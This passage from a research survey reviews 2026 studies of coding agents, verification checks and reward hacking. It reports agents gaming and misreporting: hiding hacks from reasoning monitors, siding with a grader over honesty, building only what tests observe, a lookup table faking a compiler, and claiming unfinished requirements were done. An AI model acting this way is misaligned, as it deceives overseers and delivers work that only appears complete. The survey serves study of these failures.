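As section 3 described, static judges, which see a web page without using it, led models to pad their code. The browser-based judge did not, but it differed from them in cost and coverage. A static judge with a checklist produced a ranking of eight models that correlated strongly with the human ranking (0.81 to 0.91, depending on the version), but it agreed with people on only 34–41% of head-to-head comparisons. Reinforcement learning depends on comparing individual attempts, so a judge that ranks models well can still provide a poor reward.

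The team also had a model write four versions of each page, used the browser-based judge to pick the best one, and trained the model on the selected pages. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

User feedback covers still more. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 sessions in which software engineers at its company used a coding assistant. A language model then labeled each of the engineers' replies as positive, negative or neutral about the assistant's previous work. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive; satisfied users usually just move on to the next request.

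Coding errors accounted for 56.6% of the complaints, and misunderstandings accounted for 21.1%. Engineers also objected when the assistant did more than they had asked (6.3%) or worked inefficiently (4.9%). Ordinary unit tests would rarely detect either of these last two problems.

Training the model toward the work users liked and away from the work they rejected raised its score on SWE-bench Verified to 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for imitating the same sessions without the labels. On an internal benchmark, it scored 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for imitation. The comparison is again about coverage, since both models learned from the same sessions. This feedback takes little extra effort to collect because users give it anyway. But it covers only work that an earlier model did for them, so it can't be used to grade eight fresh attempts at the same task.

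For whole projects, the team used an agent as the evaluator, and it took shortcuts of its own. It often read the code without running it. When told to run tests, it mostly tested single functions and could give good scores to projects that were broken as a whole, for example by import errors. With instructions to add end-to-end checks, it picked the best of up to four projects on 63.9% of tasks, up from 57.9%, but the average loss from its wrong picks didn't shrink. Further changes raised the share of best picks to 67.4%, but an even longer list of rules reduced it to 59.6%.

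The team then used the improved evaluator to select training examples. A model trained on 9,139 selected projects scored 23.5 on a benchmark of whole projects, compared with 21.6 for a model trained on the same number chosen at random. Training on all 19,050 available projects raised the score to 24.8 but took more computing.

### A penalty on the model's reasoning

The Qwen Team's monitor mainly examined what agents did. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and this can reveal a shortcut that isn't visible in the finished code. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe how Google accidentally extended a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning.

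Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

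The 61% drop in wording makes the change in behaviour look better than it was. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and their number also grew by 26%. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model would have hacked more overall, and someone reading its reasoning would have found fewer of the hacks.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the change, though one comparison between small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

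This experiment did not involve the cost of verification. The penalty extended the check to the model's reasoning, which then became less useful for detecting hacks. A developer who wants to use a model's reasoning as a check therefore has good reason to keep it out of the reward.

### Longer training and loyalty to the grader

As long as the grader rewards what developers want, reward-seeking looks the same as doing what they want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what models believed.

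The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set might describe a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer another, while the other set reverses these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its supposed grader prefers, the model is sensitive to what it believes the grader rewards. Stating the preference in a prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might have recognised the test.

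Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents set users against developers instead, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little during training, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to documents in general.

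In another test, the model promised a supervisor to be honest, but could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader supposedly rewards completion | Broke promise when grader supposedly rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. But its good behaviour depended much more on that belief, and a check that rewarded only finished work would have made it far less honest.

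Højmark and colleagues varied the length of training and the models' beliefs, not the cost or coverage of any real check. They also followed only one training run, and the trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others. A separate experiment with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, suggests one possible cause. After the model learned to cheat on tests during training, its behaviour shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 33. Rewarding an agent for exploiting gaps in one set of tests may therefore make it more attentive to graders in general, including whether a more thorough check is likely to run.

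## Experiments that change which checks an agent can run

A developer who can't retrain a model can still decide which checks it may run. Several experiments do this with trained agents, without changing their weights.

### Repairing bugs without running code

Lin and colleagues began with 7,745 public records of agents attempting SWE-bench tasks, covering four agent programs and twelve models. The agents ran tests 8.8 times per task on average, ranging from 2.0 for GPT-5.2 in one program to 18.7 for Claude 4 Sonnet in another. About 58% of runs passed. Late runs passed more often than early ones, perhaps because the agents were getting closer to a fix, or just because early runs are often meant to reproduce the bug and should fail.

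Such records can't show whether testing helps, since agents may test more when a task is hard. So the researchers ran an experiment with 200 repair tasks, the first 100 from each of two versions of the benchmark, SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. Three agents attempted every task: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker model. Each did so under five levels of access, for 3,000 attempts in all:

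- **Forbidden.** The prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the project's dependencies were missing.
- **Quota of one.** The agent had one point to spend. A test run cost 1 point and a plain script 0.3.
- **Quota of three.** The same, with three points.
- **Cost reminder.** The agent could run anything, but the prompt said that each run had a cost.
- **Unrestricted.** The prompt set no limits.

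At every level, agents could read and search the code. The table gives the average number of test runs attempted per task, followed by the share of tasks solved.

| Access | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 0.8 runs, 63.5% | 0.0 runs, 73.5% | 0.4 runs, 10.0% |
| Quota of one | 6.3 runs, 62.5% | 1.2 runs, 70.0% | 12.0 runs, 15.5% |
| Quota of three | 7.9 runs, 63.5% | 2.5 runs, 71.0% | 10.8 runs, 9.0% |
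| Cost reminder | 7.4 runs, 65.0% | 2.3 runs, 71.0% | 10.9 runs, 11.0% |
| Unrestricted | 9.1 runs, 65.5% | 3.3 runs, 74.0% | 11.1 runs, 10.0% |

Forbidding execution lowered the success rate of the two commercial agents by an average of 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In 400 pairs of attempts, they solved 21 tasks only with execution and 16 only without it. A rough 95% interval for the effect of allowing execution runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 4, which rules out a large benefit on these tasks but not a modest one. Lin and colleagues also formally tested whether success rates in the two conditions were equivalent to within 5 points, and could confirm this for only one of the six combinations of agent and benchmark.

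The savings were much clearer, at least for Claude Code, which used 56–62% fewer tokens and took about half as long without execution. On the Lite tasks, its attempts averaged 69,000 tokens without execution and 158,000 with it. A developer could therefore run two attempts without execution using fewer tokens than one with it, but would still need a way to choose between the two patches. Codex saved at most 13.5% of its tokens and hardly any time, because it ran few tests to begin with and used most of its tokens on other things.

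The ban relied partly on Claude Code's compliance. It still tried to run tests about 0.8 times per task, and a little under half of those attempts produced a pass or fail result. To see whether these attempts mattered, the researchers repeated the Verified tasks with Claude Code's test commands blocked by the software itself. It solved 63 of 100, compared with 67 when unrestricted and 64 when only the prompt forbade execution.

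### A price that exists only in the prompt

The cost reminder is the closest this experiment comes to changing a check's cost without changing what it covers. Codex cut its test runs by about a third and Claude Code by about a fifth, while OpenCode barely reacted. With the reminder, Claude Code solved 130 of the 200 tasks instead of 131, and Codex solved 142 instead of 148. But running a test didn't cost the agent anything, so the result measures only the response to a sentence about cost. An agent trained with slow tests might react quite differently.

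The quotas are even weaker evidence about real limits, because nothing enforced them. Claude Code made about six test runs on a budget of one. The prompt may have encouraged this by calling unused budget a "wasted opportunity".

OpenCode solved 31 tasks with a quota of one and only 20 when unrestricted. Lin and colleagues suggest that test output was filling the model's fairly small context window, since almost half of its unrestricted attempts produced no patch, compared with a quarter under the quota. But OpenCode ran slightly more tests under the quota and used at least as many tokens, so the improvement didn't come from running fewer tests. Perhaps the wording of the prompt led the model to edit sooner.

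### Why the agents' own tests added little

Many of these bugs needed only one edit. The commercial agents finished 54–66% of their attempts with a single edit, whether or not they could run code. They also rarely needed a test to find the fault. Even on tasks they failed both with and without running code, they edited at least one of the right files 84–91% of the time, with almost no difference between the two conditions.

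The agents' own tests also missed many of the wrong patches. Among repairs that the official tests rejected, and where the agent had run tests after its first edit, 81% of Claude Code's and all of Codex's had passed the agent's own checks at least once. Passing once is a weak standard, because a patch could pass one test and fail the next. The exact Claude Code percentage is also doubtful, because the counts behind it include 84 failed tasks, while the paper elsewhere says that the agent failed only 58 under both conditions. In contrast, only 11% of OpenCode's failed repairs ever passed one of its own tests.

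Other studies, including *FeatureArc* (2026), find the same weakness. In *FeatureArc*, agents build software features in stages. When an agent's own test passed at the end of a stage, the hidden tests for the new behaviour passed only 52.7% of the time, or 24.5% if the previous stage had failed. When their own final test failed, agents usually dismissed the result.

An agent's tests can have gaps even where its code is correct. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a coding agent that built a document service. The agent correctly tied each user's place in a list of results to that user, but its tests didn't check this. When the researchers planted a fault that tied the place to the login session instead, all of the agent's tests still passed, while a separate verifier found the fault.

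In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed only whether agents wrote new test files. The prompt encouraged two models to write tests and discouraged two others. All agents could still run existing tests, and the experiment used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Instruction | Tasks solved | Input tokens |
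|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 → 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 → 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 → 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 → 291 | −33% |

None of the differences in tasks solved was statistically significant, but as in Lin and colleagues' experiment, a real loss is possible. For Kimi K2, the 95% interval extends down to a loss of 6.4 points. GPT-5.2's total was unchanged because it gained 27 tasks and lost 27 others.

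Chen and colleagues also found that, in the test files of all five models that wrote enough of them to analyse, lines that printed a value outnumbered lines that checked one. Kimi K2's files for a solved task contained about 19 print statements and 3 checks. Much of what looks like testing is therefore an agent observing how the program behaves. Printing values may help the agent understand the code, but it can't by itself reject a bad patch.

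### How far the repair results reach

SWE-bench tasks come from well-known public projects whose fixes have been online for years, so a model may remember something about the answer. Lin and colleagues compared the patches that each agent wrote with and without execution. Only 24% of Claude Code's pairs and 1% of Codex's were identical, which makes word-for-word recall unlikely. But a model could remember which function the fix belongs in and still write it differently each time. Lin and colleagues also point out that Qwen2.5-Coder's training data predates SWE-bench Verified. That is only modest reassurance, because Verified was selected from an older benchmark of issues that had already been fixed in public.

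The commercial models date from late 2025, and newer ones may need execution less or use it better. Execution did not help more on complicated fixes. Of the 13 Verified tasks whose official fix changed at least four separate places, Claude Code solved six without execution and three with it, though 13 tasks are far too few to support a conclusion.

### A browser suite for a user-interface library

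In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave agents a larger job. (A different Ma led the earlier work on program verifiers.) The agents had to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components, moving it from React to Angular, two frameworks for building web pages. Users could sort and select the table's rows, resize its columns and navigate it by keyboard. The instructions asked for a reusable library of components that other programmers could put into their own applications, and explicitly not for "monolithic demos".

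The original code, about 5,800 lines, served as the specification. If the instructions were unclear, the agent could look up what the React version did.

The researchers had a suite of 222 browser tests that clicked, dragged and typed as a user would. A component does nothing until some application displays it, so the tests needed a demo page to work on. They reported only the name of each test and whether it passed, and the agents couldn't read the test code. Two agents, GitHub's Copilot CLI with Claude Opus 4.7 and with GPT-5.5, each did the job three times under three conditions, making 18 runs:

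- **No suite.** The agent had to find its own way to check the work.
- **Suite as an aid.** The agent could run the suite, and the prompt described it as "a development aid, not as the goal".
- **Suite without the warning.** The prompt dropped that phrase and told the agent to stop once the suite passed and it had covered what the task required.

Without the suite, the agents relied mainly on unit tests they wrote themselves. When the researchers later ran the 222 browser tests, the agents' libraries passed between 148 and 189 of them. In one run, Claude considered testing in a browser but decided its unit tests were enough. The library from that run missed 33 behaviours, the fewest of the six.

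Eleven of the twelve runs with access to the suite used it, and all eleven scored 221 or 222. The twelfth, a GPT-5.5 run, opened the suite's help text once and never ran a test. It scored 161, about the same as the runs without access.

### The library audit

A near-perfect score meant that the demo worked, but not necessarily the library, because an agent could write the sorting code directly in the demo instead. Ma and colleagues therefore audited four parts of each product that have to keep track of something: selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. For each part, they checked whether the library contained code that does the job and, if so, whether the demo called it.

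A part counted as *missing* if the library had no working code for it, and as *unused* if the library had the code but the demo contained its own copy and never called the original. Otherwise, it passed. A script can check whether the demo uses the library's code by looking for places where it imports or calls the library. The script counted any apparent use in the agent's favour, except importing only a type definition, which does nothing when the program runs.

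The researchers checked the audit's verdicts by disabling the library code and rerunning the relevant browser tests. In this kind of test, called an ablation, if removing something changes nothing, the product wasn't using it. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed after the library's resizing function was disabled, so the demo must have been using its own copy. The same change to a Claude run that had passed the audit broke 12 of the 29 tests. The ablations confirmed that all twelve parts the audit had marked as unused were unused, while disabling any of the three working parts chosen for comparison made tests fail.

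The table gives the score for each run, with the number of missing or unused parts in brackets.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No suite | 177 (0), 165 (0), 189 (0) | 148 (0), 166 (0), 173 (0) |
| Suite as an aid | 222 (0), 222 (0), 222 (0) | 221 (3), 222 (3), 161 (0) |
| Suite without the warning | 222 (0), 222 (1), 222 (3) | 222 (3), 221 (4), 221 (3) |

Runs with perfect scores produced libraries that ranged from sound to mostly dead code. The worst case was a GPT-5.5 run that scored 221 with no library. The agent put everything in one 1,758-line file, then reported that it had built "standalone table primitives". In another run, GPT-5.5 wrote while working that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe".

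### Two agents and two prompts

GPT-5.5 bypassed its library in all five runs where it used the suite, and in 16 of the 20 parts audited. Claude did so in two of six runs, and in 4 of 24 parts. Both of those runs lacked the warning that the suite wasn't the goal. The warning may have helped Claude, but it had no visible effect on GPT-5.5. Each condition had only three runs, and the prompt changed in several ways at once, so this is weak evidence at most.

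The difference may not come from the models alone, either. Copilot supplies each model with its own system prompt and tools, and Ma and colleagues deliberately compared the products as customers get them.

Both agents usually kept keyboard navigation in the library, even when they bypassed the library for everything else. The instructions described navigation as something to attach to a page element, and sorting and selection as separate services that the demo had to call. Attaching the library's version of navigation may have been the easiest way to make the tests pass. If so, this is the favorable case from the economic models, in which the easiest way to achieve the checked property also improves the unchecked one.

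### The neglect moves

Agents without the suite built genuine libraries but left the behaviour unfinished, while agents with it finished the behaviour and often neglected the library. Making one demanding check freely available shifted the neglect to the next property that nobody was checking, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor hurries to finish on time once punctuality earns a bonus.

Claude's runs show a milder version of the same shift. All three libraries built without the suite included the file needed to publish them as a package, along with 10 or 11 files of unit tests. None of the six built with the suite, including the four that fully passed the audit, had either. The packaging difference came partly from the choice of build tool, but that choice also changed when the suite was present.

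The experiment has a weakness here. Agents with the suite had to build a demo to run it, and they could put code in the demo instead of the library. Agents without the suite delivered no demo that the tests could use, so the researchers wrote one for each of the six libraries and connected it to the library's own functions, which made it very unlikely that those libraries would be counted as unused. The missing parts are better evidence. All six libraries built without the suite had their own code for selection, sorting and resizing, and only one lacked keyboard navigation. In the runs that used the suite, eight parts were missing altogether.

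The researchers' demos also affected the scores. An early version of one demo supplied keyboard behaviour that the library lacked, and correcting it lowered that run's score from 170 to 148. The remaining errors could be as large as eight tests per run, which is small compared with the 33 to 74 tests that these libraries failed.

One complete run of the suite took 52 seconds. Most of the effort went into writing 222 reliable tests, which the researchers had done beforehand, and into the work that the results prompted. Claude ran the suite 35 to 114 times per job and took 65 to 221 minutes, compared with 17 to 27 minutes without it.

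The library audit also takes little compute, since it only reads source code. Agents neglected the library because no check in their loop covered it, not because such a check would have taken too much compute. To close this gap, a developer could install the finished library in a fresh application and run the 222 tests there. Code hidden in the agent's demo would then earn no credit. This setup would also test whether the packaging works, but not documentation or ease of maintenance.

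### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Success hardly changed when Lin and colleagues took away the ability to run code, but when Ma and colleagues added a test suite, scores rose from between 148 and 189 to almost 222. The most obvious difference between the two experiments is the task. A bug report usually points toward one fault, which a capable model can often fix by reading the code. Rebuilding a table involves hundreds of small behaviours, such as a checkbox that appears when the pointer passes over a row, so an agent that gets nine out of ten right on the first try still has about 22 failures to find.

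The tests also differed. Lin and colleagues' agents chose their own, while Ma and colleagues' agents received the tests that would later determine their score. The same agent could gain much more from one set of tests than from another, as a calculation with invented rates shows. Suppose that 40% of first patches are wrong, and that an agent can repair half of the faults it learns about. If its own tests detect a fifth of the wrong patches, testing fixes 4% of all attempts. If misleading failures also cause it to break 4% of the correct patches, it loses 2.4% of all attempts, for a net gain of 1.6 percentage points. With a supplied suite that detects every wrong patch and never fails a correct one, it would gain 20 points.

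Seen this way, the studies largely agree. Ma and colleagues' agents could run code in every condition, and those without the suite still built and tested their libraries, but their tests missed dozens of faults. Similarly, Lin and colleagues' agents produced incorrect patches that passed the agents' own checks. Neither experiment suggests that an agent's self-written tests are a good substitute for the tests used to judge its work.

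It's harder to say how much depends on the software being interactive. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gave recent models 105 tasks involving websites, games, mobile apps and server tools. In one condition, agents could edit code and run builds, tests and scripts. In the other, they could also see the running application and operate it with a mouse and keyboard. With that added access, GPT-6 Astra's average success rose from 11% to 60%.

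Most of that gain had little to do with checking. In 63 of the tasks, part of the requirement was visible only in the application, for example in a drawing of how a set of gears should fit together, so an agent without screenshots couldn't know what to build. On these tasks, eight models gained an average of 24 to 48 points, depending on the type of software. On the other 42 tasks, where the instructions and code specified everything, the average change was zero for websites and −0.6 points for games.

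An agent that can run scripts can sometimes check interactive behaviour with less effort. For a repair to the number game 2048, one agent without screenshots loaded the game's code, simulated key presses and timers, and tested whether a restart worked. The averages hide differences between models, and the scoring slightly disadvantaged the visual condition, because on web tasks a correct patch counted there only if the agent had also looked at a screenshot. Wang and colleagues also describe a case where looking helped. GPT-6 Astra fixed a fault in resizing an object, then dragged the object out of its frame, found that it could no longer be selected, and fixed that too. Two other models fixed only the first fault before submitting their work.

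More information from a browser can coincide with worse results. In *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026), a separate model inspected the live page after an agent failed its first attempt at a web task, then passed on its findings for a second attempt. With these reports, the share of tasks solved within two attempts rose from 26.6% to 28.1% for a weaker model but fell from 44.5% to 37.7% for a stronger one. The drop may be partly chance, since two failures on one task ended the whole project and the stronger model also did worse on its first attempts.

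*CUA-SWE* and *WatchPoint* let agents learn more about a running page, but neither gave them a list of everything the page should do, which the 222 test names provided. This suggests that the supplied suite accounts for more of Ma and colleagues' gain than browser access does. To test this directly, researchers could give agents a browser and ask them to write their own end-to-end tests for the table. They could also run the reverse experiment and supply the official tests during SWE-bench repairs, which would show how much of Lin and colleagues' small effect comes from the easy tasks and how much from the weak tests.

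## Benchmarks that hold back the more expensive check

Agents that used Ma and colleagues' browser suite were scored on the same tests they had worked with, so a near-perfect score was weak evidence about the library behind the demo. Many benchmarks avoid this by splitting the checks. The agent can run one set as often as it likes, but the benchmark scores the finished work on a fuller, held-out set that the agent never sees. The difference between the two scores shows how badly the visible checks could mislead someone who relied on them.

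### Features that work only separately

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to build 30 pieces of systems software from scratch. In the researchers' reference versions, these range from a parser for the JSON data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent gets a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, each of which exercises one feature. The held-out tests combine those features the way a real user would. A task has 59 visible and 93 held-out tests on average, and the reference program passes them all.

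The benchmark's main measure is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

In one task, agents had to build a SQL database. Separate visible tests check whether it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might combine all three in one query, for example by joining employees to their departments, grouping them by department and keeping only some groups. Agents often wrote separate code for each feature. Each piece passed its own test, but the grouping code couldn't find the columns that the join had added. One such database passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

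Zhao and colleagues tested Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with six other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. Visible scores were close to perfect in most settings. Claude Code's held-out scores were 43 to 48 points lower than its visible scores, and no model closed the gap completely. Models that did better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps.

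The gap also tended to be larger on larger programs. Its 90th percentile, the level that nine in ten runs stay below, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, or about 8 points per doubling. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

That trend describes bad runs rather than typical ones, and code size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R-squared = 0.21). Code size also varies with other differences between the tasks, such as programming language. Seven of the nine shortest tasks use Python, and none of the longest do.

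The number of visible tests also did not grow in proportion to the code. Short tasks averaged one visible test per 96 lines of the reference program, and long tasks averaged one per 840. Zhao and colleagues argue, as Wang and Huang do, that the connections between a program's parts multiply much faster than the tests.

### More search doesn't close the gap

In SpecBench, an outer program repeatedly asks the agent for a new version of the software. Zhao and colleagues compared three such programs. Linear refines one version after another, Autoresearch does the same but keeps the version with the best visible score, and AIDE explores several branches.

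More rounds didn't reliably narrow the gap. The typical gap, averaged over the middle half of the runs, stayed above zero throughout. With AIDE and Linear, it rose later in the search. It was flatter with Autoresearch, but the worst gaps persisted and, in several settings, grew.

In one AIDE run, on a task to build a C compiler, an early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Codex also ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a version that looked up the answers instead of compiling anything. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. AIDE selected it because its visible score was higher. The model's weights never changed during the run, so selection alone was enough to replace a partly working compiler with the lookup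 table.

SpecBench's held-out tests cover more than the visible ones, but nothing suggests that they take much longer to run. An earlier study by the same team, included in the appendix, comes closer to comparing a quick check with a slower one. In that study, agents tried to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one calculation for a neural network. The visible check timed the kernel alone, while the held-out check put it into a complete model and measured how fast the model trained.

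The study covered 43 kernels and three models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel ran faster by itself but the complete model trained no faster, or the test of the complete model failed. The gap between success on the visible check and on the held-out one grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

Zhao and colleagues count all of these cases as reward hacking. Some may have been, since an agent can make a kernel faster by leaving out calculations that training needs. But if a kernel accounts for 2% of training time, making it twice as fast saves 1%, which measurement noise could easily hide. A real improvement to a kernel that takes up little of the training time could therefore be counted as a hack.

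The team also tried having the model occasionally review its own work for exploits instead of using the held-out check, but the results were too erratic to give much reason to rely on self-review. When the model reviewed its work after a random 15% of steps, the hacking rate on kernels fell from 78.5% to 61.5%, but at 10% or 20% of steps, the rate was slightly higher than with no review. On a set of algorithm-design problems, reviewing every apparent improvement raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

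### Inability or reward hacking?

Zhao and colleagues also describe SpecBench's gap as reward hacking. They reason that the specification requires everything the held-out tests check, so a program that truly complied would pass both sets. This is true of the program, but an agent whose program fails was not necessarily gaming the tests. The agent may have tried and failed to build a complete database.

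Zhao and colleagues' inspection of the programs supports this milder reading. Deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. Far more often, features didn't work together or the program mishandled unusual cases, and they describe the SQL failure as not deliberate. One would also expect a lack of skill to produce larger gaps in weaker models. All of these programs count as reward hacking under the broad definition in section 1, but a monitor that catches cheating won't fix failures that occur because an agent doesn't know how to design a database.

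To see whether agents lacked only feedback, Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. The researchers conclude that richer tests help when an agent has the ability but lacks feedback, and can backfire when the combinations are hard to get right.

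The SQL result is weaker than it looks. That task has only 11 held-out tests, so a 26-point change is about three tests. The gap can also shrink without any improvement in the program. If a database passes 100% of the visible tests and 65% of the held-out ones, harder visible tests could lower its visible score to 80% and shrink the gap from 35 points to 15. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero. For someone choosing software, the held-out score is more useful than the gap.

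Benchmarks of this kind can't show why an agent failed. An agent that does badly on held-out tests may have been trained on narrow tests, may have chosen to stop once the visible tests passed, or may have lacked the skill to do better. Giving the same agent the held-out tests and more time could show whether it has the skill. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to compare two models trained with different checks, as in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, but benchmarks usually test finished commercial models.

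Lack of skill is sometimes an unlikely explanation for failing held-out tests. Zhao and colleagues also tested Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers had tested it during development on a demanding suite of more than 900 programs, and it passed them all. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of its failures involved invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that accepts two. Counting a function's arguments is much easier than generating correct machine code, but the development suite contained only valid programs, so it didn't test whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

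Scores dropped even more steeply on a newer benchmark, *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), in which coding agents build or improve other agents to meet a user's requirements. According to Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026), systems that scored above 90 on the examples averaged 9.9 on unseen tests. The failures were again mixed, with some agents fitting their work to the visible cases and others delivering code that looked complete but did little when it ran.

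### Finishing the whole assignment

A developer usually wants finished work rather than a high proportion of passed tests. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) measures both. It has 101 assignments, each based on a different real software project, and places the agent in a simulated company with 26 colleagues. The agent starts with a brief handoff note and has to collect requirements from colleagues and company records, resolve contradictions, and write the software. The benchmark then runs private tests on the result.

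Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, gives further details. The handoff note averages just over 200 words, the important requirements are spread among about six colleagues, and the agent has eight hours. A typical reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files. An assignment counts as complete only if every one of its tests passes. Of the eleven models, these three did best:

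| Model | Tests of new behaviour passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

The researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving all the requirements at the start. Both models' test pass rates rose by about 16 percentage points, but neither model completed more assignments.

It is surprising that the completion rate stayed at 8%. Suppose each assignment had several equally difficult parts, and the agent got each one right or wrong independently. GPT-6 Astra's original results would fit five or six parts, since 0.629 raised to the fifth or sixth power is about 0.08. Raising its success on each part to 79% should then have raised the completion rate to about 27%. Because it didn't, the failures can't have been spread so evenly. Perhaps most assignments contained at least one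 part that GPT-6 Astra couldn't build even with full instructions, or whose absence it didn't notice.

In a closer analysis of Claude Opus 5.5, the agent had known the requirement behind 56% of the failed tests that researchers could trace to one. It stopped with work still outstanding in 49 runs. It also reported 826 requirements as done, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests.

Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played all the simulated colleagues, and real ones might have been more or less helpful. But the difference between partial and complete success appears elsewhere too. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents building payment systems in a benchmark by Stripe scored 78.1% on average, while only 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

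Low completion rates may not last. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates 56 nine-hour workdays, each with routine duties and a project that depends on colleagues. A workday counts as complete only if the agent meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2, which wasn't among the leading models in *SWE-CoWork*, completed 69.6% of the workdays, while 13 of the 18 models tested completed fewer than 20%. Rates on the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, because running an office is different work from writing 3,000 lines of code, but the *ORGWorld* result shows that an agent can score well above single digits under a strict standard of completion.

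### Maintainers and attackers

Code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the people responsible for a project. In METR's study, described in section 1, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Maintainers have to repeat that review for every new agent, whereas a held-out test suite can grade a new model overnight. Until they review more patches, METR's result describes only older agents.

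Security poses a different problem because ordinary tests check that software does what its users want, while attackers look for something it should not allow. For example, a download feature may deliver every file a user is entitled to and pass all its tests, but also send the password file to anyone who types the right path.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) describes SusVibes, a benchmark in which each task asks for a feature that a human programmer on a real project once implemented with a security hole, which the project later fixed. The request describes what the feature should do but doesn't mention the security risk, since people who leave programming to an agent often don't know about it. One set of tests checks that the feature works, and another checks that an attack through the original hole fails.

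*SecureVibeBench* (2025) classifies patches more finely, as incorrect, correct but vulnerable, correct but suspicious, or correct and secure. A vulnerable patch contains the specific security hole being tested for. A suspicious patch avoids that hole, but a program that scans the code without running it has found some other possible risk. The scan is much easier to apply to new code because nobody has to construct an attack, but it raises false alarms, so the benchmark keeps its findings in a separate category.

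Both benchmarks concentrate on code that humans have got wrong before, so a high rate of insecure patches on them wouldn't mean that an agent writes insecure code as often in ordinary work. A low rate wouldn't prove that its code is safe either, because tests for known vulnerabilities provide little evidence about new ones.

### Code that has to change again

Some weaknesses in software show only when somebody tries to extend it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 problems, each with three to eight stages, 196 in total. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. It then has to add support for two more languages, search by code structure, automatic repair of matches, and finally support for three further languages. An agent that wrote the rules for Python directly into the search code will have a lot to rewrite.

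At each stage, the agent gets a new specification and its own earlier code, but not its earlier conversation. It never sees the tests or their results. Orlanski and colleagues compared 15 models, and GPT-5.5 did best overall:

| What the code had to pass | Stages passed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Tests of behaviour stated in the specification | 66.8% |
| All tests for the current stage | 28.1% |
| All tests for the current and earlier stages | 14.8% |

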